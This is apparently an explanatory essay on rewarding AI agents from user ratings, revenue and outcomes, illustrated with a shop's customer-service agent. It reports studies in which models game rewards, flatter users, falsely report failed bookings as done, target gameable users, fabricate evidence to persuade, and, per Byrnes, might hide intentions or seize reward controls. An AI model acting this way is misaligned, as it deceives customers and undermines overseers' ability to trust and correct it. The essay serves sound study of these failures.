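In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of the reward came from edits and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but asking remained the safer choice however rarely the model edited, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not stepped in. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though it has not published the new formula. One possible repair is to subtract a small penalty, c, for each question. Asking then has the higher expected reward only when 2p − 1 is below −c, so a penalty of 0.4 lowers the threshold for p from 50% to 30%.

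A shop's customer service agent that is scored only on conversations it finishes would hand the awkward ones to support staff. If it loses points for disputed refunds, it might keep asking customers for more photographs of the boots they want to return until they give up. The shop therefore needs to score every conversation, including those that customers abandon, staff take over or a software fault cuts short.

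Jackson and colleagues find these cases encouraging. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation simply earns a higher score, but real users with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. Their examples only partly support this. They credit monitoring with catching the excess questions, and they do not explain how Cursor found the broken calls. They also note that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must improve the model, but finding such a reward is the problem trainers face.

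### When users liked the wrong model

OpenAI had a serious failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because of this change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

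OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

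OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how adding a signal can reverse a ranking.

| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Total, ratings weighted 10% | Total, ratings weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The honest reply scores higher until the ratings get about 43% of the weight. Above that point, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal is unchanged.

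OpenAI missed the problem in testing. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good but included no sycophancy test that could affect the launch decision. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. That test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it relied heavily on the kind of user approval that training had just raised. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user signals and launched it. The company has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

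Four employees told the New York Times that users of the test version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, carried in Khaleej Times). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. Ratings and user behaviour both favoured HH, which was the wrong choice.

It is less clear how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not reported a test that separates them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented model families, using three benchmarks. The models already had at least 92% of their later score before any training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage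 points on average. The largest later jump, from 81.8% to 93.5%, followed a stage that used verifiable rewards. But these models learned from fixed preference datasets rather than a live stream of thumbs ratings, so the findings don't rule out that OpenAI's new signal contributed to the flattery.

The way a trainer asks for a preference also matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much answers agreed with users in three preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a study of diverse values in which people in five countries compare answers. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement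 was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

The datasets contain different questions and people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. It still suggests that a shop would learn more by asking "Was this advice right for you?" than "Did you like this reply?" Personal information is another risk, because the shop agent reads the customer's history before it replies. In the same study, putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

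### Finding the customers who can be fooled

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that training on ratings can also teach a model to treat a few susceptible users badly and everyone else well.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, in four simulated settings. Another language model played the users, who asked for help with problems such as gambling, tried to book tickets, wanted advice on a risky choice, or discussed politics. It also rated the replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns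 from examples labelled good or bad, and then repeated the process with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give low ratings when the agent admitted it. The agent therefore learned to report that the booking had gone through. In the shop, an agent whose refund tool had crashed could earn a thumbs-up by falsely reporting success.

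In Williams and colleagues' first experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings. They then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user came with a short profile, and the gameable ones had traits such as being easily convinced. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving appropriate advice to the other 98%.

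The arithmetic of ratings explains why. Suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If q is the chance that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more only when

5q > 6(1 − q), or q > 55%

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that treats everyone alike should give honest advice. But if a phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of gameable users and 1% of other users, about 65% of users with that phrase are gameable (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098)). Training then favours harmful encouragement for users with the phrase and honest advice for everyone else.

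The cue doesn't need to describe a weakness. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable and only favourite colour distinguished them from the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another test, all users started with identical profiles and messages, so the model had to identify the gameable ones during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the rest.

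Ordinary checks often miss this behaviour. If the agent mistreats 2% of customers, an owner who reads 50 random transcripts has a 36% chance of seeing no mistreatment. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training, and there was no difference when 2% of users were gameable.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing in general safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the agent stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

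Similar behaviour appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The study's main weakness is its simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some settings were unrealistic, such as a tool that always fails. They argue that this matters less because a small minority of exploitable users is enough for targeting to emerge. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

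No direct replication with live users seems to have appeared, but other work supports parts of the argument. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators on factual and coding questions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 233 people in which agents with hidden aims could steer participants' financial and emotional decisions, even without using established psychological tactics. The researchers built those agents to manipulate, so the trial confirms that people are susceptible but not that training on ratings would teach an agent to exploit them.

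### What users can notice

Cursor's claim that users expose reward hacking is most plausible when a user sees the failure and is affected by it. A programmer whose code won't run, for example, will complain or undo the edit. The evidence is against the claim when users don't notice the harm.

Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

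Among users who had apparently been harmed, ratings reflected the harm only when the users recognised it. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written for them, were rated well below average and often included signs of regret.

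This evidence is observational. Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same people would have rated a better answer, and their classifiers make mistakes. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts that invited distortion, selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of distorting answers much. A broader training signal may therefore reduce the influence of user approval without correcting the distortion.

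Experiments give stronger evidence that people can want more of something that leaves them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. When participants discussed their own real conflicts, the conversation also made them more certain that they were right and more eager to keep using the AI.

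OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, but treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better signal than time spent, because a person who has solved a problem may leave quickly. However, return visits still can't distinguish a useful assistant from one that people come back to for reassurance.

Some users defend an agreeable model even after others have criticised it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). They may have had good reasons to value GPT-4o's warmth, but a trainer who sees only ratings and visits cannot tell whether they did.

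For the shop, the deciding question is what the customer knows when she responds.

| What the agent did | When she could find out | Likely signal that day |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a link to the wrong boots | At once | Complaint |
| Reported a refund that had failed | When she checks her bank account | Thumbs-up |
| Recommended boots that aren't waterproof | In Scotland | Thumbs-up, then a purchase |
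| Persuaded her that she wasn't owed a refund | Perhaps never | Thumbs-up |

The owner can include some of these discoveries in the signal by asking users again later, once the refund should have arrived or the trip is over. After the April episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction for a similar reason. Asking later would catch the failed refund and the wet feet, but fewer people may answer, and it would still miss the customer who never learns that she was owed money. Finding that case requires a check against the order records and the refund policy.

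Until the owner has such checks, complaints and thumbs-down ratings are more useful as a list of conversations to read than as a reward. Most of them mark a problem that somebody noticed, and staff can check whether the agent was at fault. A thumbs-up is harder to use, because it can come from a customer who was served well or from one who was misled without noticing.

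## What revenue measures, and how well it can teach

Buying boots takes the customer's money and returning them takes her time, so those choices are better evidence of what she thought of the advice than a thumbs-up, which takes neither. Outcome metrics such as sales, refunds and repeat purchases record these choices. They are also all in dollars, so the owner doesn't have to decide how many points politeness is worth.

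### Rewards that need no judge

Unlike the rubrics, revenue rewards long answers or extra disclaimers only when they lead a customer to buy. Using revenue also removes the judge model and its mistakes. Style can still raise revenue by persuading people, so the signal becomes vulnerable to customers' mistakes instead of the judge's.

Rewarding outcomes can also reinforce a method that no judge would have thought of. Suppose the agent happens to ask some customers to measure their feet in the evening, when feet are slightly larger, and those customers return fewer boots. A judge who had never heard of this might mark the request as padding, but a reward based on returns would reinforce it.

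In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make this the centre of a proposal for AI in general. They object to training on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as profit, sales, costs and exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by saying that a cake was tasty after eating it, whereas an expert's approval of the recipe is prejudgement. By this standard, the customer who writes from Scotland about her wet feet gives a grounded reward, but the judge model doesn't.

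MONA gives up surprising strategies for safety, whereas Silver and Sutton want them. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. AlphaProof is good evidence that agents can learn a great deal from experience when a program can check every result, but it is weak evidence of how much they can learn from profit, which nobody can check as reliably.

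They accept that a single signal would not let users steer an agent toward whatever they want. Their suggestion is a reward function that picks and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's feedback adjusts over time. They imagine a neural network doing this, but a weighted sum shows the idea:

R = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

The agent learns to maximise R at the lower level, and the feedback adjusts the weights at the upper level so that agents trained on R satisfy the user.

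Suppose an hour of pushing sales brings the shop $30 this month and two angry emails, while an hour of solving problems brings $10 and no angry emails. If R counts only revenue, the agent pushes sales. If the owner complains about the emails and the reward function learns to subtract more than $10 for each one, pushing sales earns less than 30 − 20 = $10 and the agent switches to solving problems. One complaint could redirect thousands of conversations, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to have a large effect. They compare the process to people setting goals for each other and revising them when they see someone gaming the system, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

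### Whether feedback can rescue a bad signal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this kind of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience but thinks the essay's plan for steering it would fail. Byrnes (2025) argues this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, using the essay's own examples. An agent rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. If user feedback is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to force the user to approve.

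His main objection to the two-level scheme is that the upper level can only choose among the rewards available to it. He imagines feedback setting the weights on 100 signals, though he warns that he may have misread a vague description. If every possible weighting leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, he argues, choosing cleverly between them doesn't help.

Byrnes grants that trial and error works for now. Developers train an agent, see it misbehave, change the reward and train again, and he expects this to remain profitable for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to get around correction, for example by hiding their intentions. A reward based only on the next hour would reduce the danger but also lose the long-term planning that the essay promises.

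One reader of the post suggested that a sympathiser of Silver's might say developers will have time to fix the problem before agents can do irreversible harm. Byrnes answered that this assumes a workable solution exists. Another reader argued that gaming would hold back an agent's abilities as well as its good behaviour, so companies would have to solve it to make progress.

Byrnes's response to the second reader matters more for the shop. He suggested giving a person a reward button and telling them not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. If the task is to make money, they can wait until some time after the money is in the bank and investigate how the agent earned it. The reader objected that waiting for people would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that people would judge only the finished result, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them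 dry without knowing how to make one. He expects the button to work until the agent can seize it, but not for research on AI alignment, because people find wrong arguments convincing. The reader was more hopeful, since checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

Revenue that the owner counts only after refunds and an audit is a modest version of this button. It is a reasonable reward for an agent that has no access to the accounts. The agent must also be able to learn from rare, late rewards, and Byrnes says nobody has yet invented algorithms that do this well in complex settings.

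The point about weightings applies even to a weak agent. The owner's feedback can reweight only the signals that the shop records. If a customer never finds out that the agent misled her, her case may not show up in complaints, returns or sales, so no weighting of those signals will reliably penalise the agent.

### Paying for one part of the job

Employers have faced a similar problem for much longer. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr collected examples from many kinds of organisation. Universities hoped for good teaching but rewarded research. Orphanages were meant to place children in homes, but directors whose budgets depended on the number of children in their care had a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed this partly on a fascination with simple, countable measures, and monthly revenue is such a measure.

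The shop's two ways of spending an hour look different over a whole year. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of the goods.

| One hour spent on | This month | Later in the year | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing sales | $30 | −$50 | −$20 |
| Solving problems | $10 | $40 | $50 |

An agent that switched eight hours a day from solving problems to pushing sales would raise the day's contribution to this month's revenue from $80 to $240, but the day's full value would fall from $400 to −$160.

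The losses do reach the shop's accounts eventually, but that alone doesn't correct the agent. Suppose each hour of pushing brings in $30 that month and costs the shop $5 a month for the next ten months, and the agent pushes for one hour every month. In the seventh month, the $30 gain only cancels the losses from the six earlier hours. From the eleventh month on, the pushing loses the shop $20 every month. An agent rewarded for the current month's revenue still gains $30 by pushing for another hour, because that month's losses come from earlier hours, which it can't undo.

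It might seem enough that revenue and long-term profit usually rise together, since healthy shops tend to have good months. George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed why it isn't. What matters is whether the actions that raise the measure are also the ones that raise the value. In a simple version of his model, the employer pays a share of the measure, and effort on each activity becomes steadily more costly to the worker. The best share is

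share = sum of (effect on measure × effect on value) / sum of (effect on measure)²

For the shop, this gives (30 × −20 + 10 × 50) / (30² + 10²) = −100 / 1,000, or −0.1. The best share is negative, so zero is the best non-negative share the owner could choose. By the same formula, a bigger effect on the measure can make things worse if it comes from the wrong activity.

Baker's formula treats each activity separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, added the competition between them. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. In the two-task case, the employer can measure one task but not the other, and the best rate of pay for the measured task is

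rate = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + risk)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. Each extra unit of effort on the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured task by d units. The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.

Suppose an hour of honest selling is worth $20 to the shop, an hour of careful service is worth $50, and risk doesn't matter. If selling drives out no service, the best rate for selling is $20 an hour. If each extra hour of selling drives out 12 minutes of service (d = 0.2), the best rate falls to 20 − 0.2 × 50 = $10. At 24 minutes (d = 0.4), it falls to zero, even though the measure is accurate and selling is worth something.

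Holmstrom and Milgrom also found conditions under which a flat wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This holds when the worker cares only about total effort and will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, and when the employer gets nothing if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task. Any bonus would then move all the effort to the measured task. Their best-known illustration is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would drive out curiosity and creative thinking.

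An AI agent doesn't tire or worry about its income, so the parts of the model about risk and effort don't carry over directly. The competition between tasks does, since selling takes up conversations the agent could spend solving problems. A flat wage corresponds to a weight of zero on revenue, which leaves the agent behaving as it was previously trained to. That is a good choice only if the agent already gives decent service.

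Under the same model, it can also help to split the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The shop could reward one agent for the sales from its back-in-stock notices, and leave revenue out of the reward for the agent that handles complaints. The two agents would still share customers, though, so a pushy notice from the first could lead to a complaint for the second.

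### Why revenue is hard to learn from

Even when the owner is willing to wait for the full value, the delay makes the signal hard to use. In the example above, the reward for an hour's work takes most of a year to arrive. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, a four-month wait would span nearly 600 versions, so the results would come from a model the shop had long since replaced.

Noise is a bigger obstacle than most shop owners would expect. Suppose 2.0% of customers who talk to the old agent buy something, and the new agent raises this to 2.1%, which is 5% more orders. The rule of thumb applied earlier to dissatisfied follow-ups gives the number of customers needed for each version:

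16 × p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001² ≈ 314,000

Here p is the purchase rate and δ is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. At 200 conversations a day, the test would take about eight and a half years because the difference is so small compared with the variation between customers. Each customer's result is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 140 times the difference.

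Revenue is even noisier, because orders vary in size. If orders average $100 with a standard deviation of $100, detecting the same 5% rise in revenue per customer takes about 634,000 customers for each version. Larger improvements take far fewer customers to detect. A rise in the purchase rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,100 for each version, which the shop would have in a month. A small shop can therefore use sales to confirm that an agent is much better or much worse, but only a very large retailer can detect small improvements this way. Training is harder than testing two finished versions, because it requires working out which of many choices in a conversation made the difference.

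Attribution is a separate problem that more data doesn't solve. A conversation doesn't necessarily cause the sale that follows it. If the agent can choose which website visitors to approach, and its reward counts every sale to a visitor it talked to, it can increase its reward by approaching people who would have bought anyway.

| Visitors | Buy without the agent | Buy with the agent | Sales credited per 1,000 | Sales caused per 1,000 |
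|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already at the checkout | 60% | 61% | 610 | 10 |
| Unsure about their size | 10% | 15% | 150 | 50 |

The agent learns to focus on customers at the checkout, where it gets four times the credit while providing a fifth of the benefit. Bad weather, holidays and a competitor's stock problems can also raise sales while a new agent happens to be running.

Finally, the shop's revenue leaves out some losses to other people. If the agent talks a customer into $120 boots when an $80 pair would have done, the shop gains $40 and she loses $40, so the reward rises with no overall gain. An agent that sells quickly by promising that "a colleague will sort out the details" takes up the support staff's time. The owner can put a price on that time and subtract it. The customer's loss is much harder to price, so the specification has to protect her with rules and checks. The next section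 covers the evidence on how agents trained or told to sell treat customers.

### Repairs and what they assume

**Randomised comparison.** The standard way to tell whether a new agent changed revenue is to assign customers at random to the old or new agent, so that weather and holidays affect both groups equally. This assumes that the agent serving one group doesn't affect what the other group buys. Suppose the shop has 100 pairs of a popular boot and would sell 50 to each group with the old agent. If the new agent sells faster, its group may buy 60 pairs and leave 40 for the other group. The new agent then appears to sell 50% more, but the shop has sold the same 100 pairs it would have sold with the old agent.

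Because the policy's replies are partly random, the trainer can also compare what followed from different replies to similar messages, as in an experiment. This comparison measures the agent's effect only if the reward covers the same customers whatever the agent does. If the reward counted every visitor's purchase, whether or not the agent approached them, hovering at the checkout would raise expected sales by 0.01 per visitor, and helping with sizes would raise them by 0.05.

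The trainer can reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, which is a prediction of what each customer would have spent anyway, based for example on past orders. If the prediction has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains. With ρ = 0.5, the test above needs about 235,000 customers for each version instead of 314,000. Past orders predict rare purchases only weakly, however, and ρ = 0.2 reduces the number of customers needed by only 4%. The prediction must use only what the shop knew before the agent acted. If it uses the customer's mood at the end of the conversation, it subtracts part of the agent's effect.

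**Longer windows.** Counting later months moves the reward closer to the full value. Suppose the later effects in the example arrive evenly over ten months. With two extra months counted, pushing still scores higher than solving problems ($20 against $18), but with three it scores lower ($15 against $22). The owner can therefore rank the two correctly without waiting a full year, as long as the harm arrives steadily. If the loss appears only when the customer decides where to buy next winter's boots, a window that ends before that decision would miss it.

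A longer window also adds noise. If each month adds about the same amount of unrelated variation, a four-month total has four times the variance of a one-month total, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many customers. The shop may also have to delete the records before the window closes.

The revenue total should leave out refunded sales, so that the agent earns nothing for boots that customers return. But subtracting only the refunds the agent pays would reward it for refusing them. A program should therefore subtract the refunds the shop owes under its policy, whether or not the agent paid them.

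**Surrogate outcomes.** A trainer can also predict the late outcome from early ones. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term results into a prediction of the long-term result, using older data that contain both. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

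Suppose the shop's records from last year show how much profit customers brought in over eleven months, depending on what had happened by day 30.

| After 30 days | Profit over the next 11 months | Share, old agent | Share, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the boots, no further complaint | $60 | 70% | 76% |
| Returned the boots | $35 | 20% | 18% |
| Complained again | $10 | 10% | 6% |

Multiplying the shares by the profits gives $50.00 per customer for the old agent and $52.50 for the new one. The owner gets this estimate after a month instead of a year.

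The method needs random assignment or something equivalent. It also assumes that the early results capture the agent's whole effect on the late result, and that the link between early and late results is the same now as it was in the old data. Both assumptions can fail together. If the extra 6% of customers who kept their boots did so because the new agent made returns tiresome, and they will bring in $10 each instead of $60, the true figure is 0.06 × $50 = $3 lower, or $49.50, and the new agent is worse than the old one.

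Unlike the job-training programme, a policy trained on the index would adjust itself to raise it, and would learn any way of changing the early results, including ways that last year's records don't contain. A surrogate is therefore safer for comparing finished versions of the agent than for training one. In either use, the owner has to keep collecting the real year-end figures, because there is no other way to tell whether the early results still predict them.

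## What agents do when sales or profit is the goal

Some researchers train a model on an outcome, such as whether a customer picks its sales pitch. Others leave the weights unchanged and write a goal such as "maximise profit" into the model's instructions. Only the training experiments show what a sales reward teaches, but the two described here used small models and simulated people. The instruction experiments used much stronger models and show how those models already behave when told to pursue profit. This matters to a trainer because, if an agent already lies occasionally to close a sale, a sales reward can reinforce the lying.

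### Training on customers' choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that a simulated audience would prefer. In the sales task, each model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. It was told to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description. It wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose a pitch.

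El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and trains the model on the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what all 20 customers wrote about the pitches. Unlike a win or loss alone, these comments can show which part of a pitch worked.

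The evaluation compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked the pitches for anything that US consumer law might treat as unfair or deceptive, and agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches.

| Model and method | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
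| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

El and Zou say in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first two rows show that the two figures come from different methods. "Sales" here means contests won. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show whether better pitches would persuade more people to buy at all.

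The absolute changes are small. Llama with text feedback wrote roughly three more misleading pitches per thousand, and Qwen with rejection fine-tuning wrote roughly five more. Customers barely preferred Qwen's new pitches, so the extra misstatements brought almost no gain.

### How firm the result is

GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. For Llama with text feedback, two of the checks gave the same rate before and after training, 2.54%, so the whole 14% rise comes from the other check. By the rule of thumb used earlier for purchase rates, reliably detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would require about 35,000 pitches from each version, but El and Zou had 1,024.

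The direction of the change is better supported than its size. A repeat of the experiment used a second audience of customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The combinations share the same untrained models, so they are not independent, but the consistent rise is still more convincing than any single figure. The largest rise was in Llama with the second audience, from 2.44% to 3.58%.

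Results were less consistent outside sales. In the social-media task, where the models wrote posts about news articles, training with text feedback raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%. This 188.6% increase is the paper's most striking figure. The same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%. The check treated any number missing from the source article as disinformation, so it flagged a post that gave 80 deaths where the article said at least 78.

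El and Zou also showed real people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. El and Zou calculated that chance alone would very rarely produce such a result (p = 0.00016), but they treated the 925 answers as independent. The answers came from only 38 people judging the same products, so the true uncertainty is larger. The participants also didn't spend any of their own money.

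At a rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. The preference must therefore have come almost entirely from honest improvements in the writing. This is encouraging for the shop because it suggests that an agent would lose few of the sales it had learned to make if false claims were blocked.

The main limit of the experiment is that simulated customers never receive the product. In one example, a trained model described a Garmin watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer could return the case if it turned out to be made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, and they suggest repeating the training with human feedback. They also point out that AI assistants may increasingly shop for people, which would make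 simulated buyers fairly accurate models of real ones.

When the researchers tried to train a commercial model, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data as unsafe. They met no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### Training on a change of mind

A sales agent has to change what a customer believes before it can change what she buys. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for changing beliefs. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with one model playing the prosecutor and another playing a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction and a fixed list of evidence for each case, which the juror could not see. The researchers could check the prosecutor's claims against this list to see whether it had invented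 anything.

After each turn, the juror stated how likely it thought the defendant was to be guilty, from 0 to 1. The reward was

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score checked only that the reply had the right layout. Wei and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters by GRPO for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. After training, a juror who had begun at 10% therefore ended at about 96% on average.

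Over the same run, the smaller model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, it cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the latest of the trials took place in 1913, before surveillance video existed. By step 100, nearly every game in training against the stubborn juror contained some false information, compared with 73% of games in training against a neutral juror who started at 0.5.

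After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more claims in tasks outside the training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house by describing features such as a garage or a basement. In another, a nutritionist advises a patient. This is the most worrying finding for an owner, because an agent trained to persuade customers about boots might start inventing facts about deliveries.

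### Why the reward did not favour honesty

The reward depended only on the juror's belief, so it could favour honest arguments only if they changed the juror's mind more than dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 transcripts and checked each for 42 strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable and 11 misaligned. They measured how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts.

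The strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief in the juror included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it, and telling the juror what to believe. They also included acceptable strategies such as logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgments). Because both kinds earned high rewards, training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. A prosecutor can also invent unlimited evidence after using up the real evidence in a case.

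The experiment made lying unusually effective because the juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true. An invented note therefore counted for as much as a real one. Shop customers are more suspicious of sales talk, but they can't see the stock database either, and many will believe a specific claim about waterproofing.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the model whether each was true. As training went on, the fabrications became easier to recognise, but the model became worse at recognising them. It made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately. So training seems to have weakened the model's grasp of the evidence as well as encouraging it to go beyond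 that evidence.

### What reduced the misconduct

The researchers tried instructions, honest examples, penalties and better detection of fabrications, all with the stubborn juror. They trained the penalised models for 200 steps and most of the others for 100.

| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per game (4B model, 8B model) | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt | 6% and 14% fewer before training | The effect faded quickly |
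| The list, plus fine-tuning on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini | 45% and 16% fewer before training | The effect faded, but the models stayed somewhat more honest |
| The list, plus a penalty for each misaligned strategy | 57% and 55% fewer after training | The shift in belief grew by 27% and 26% |
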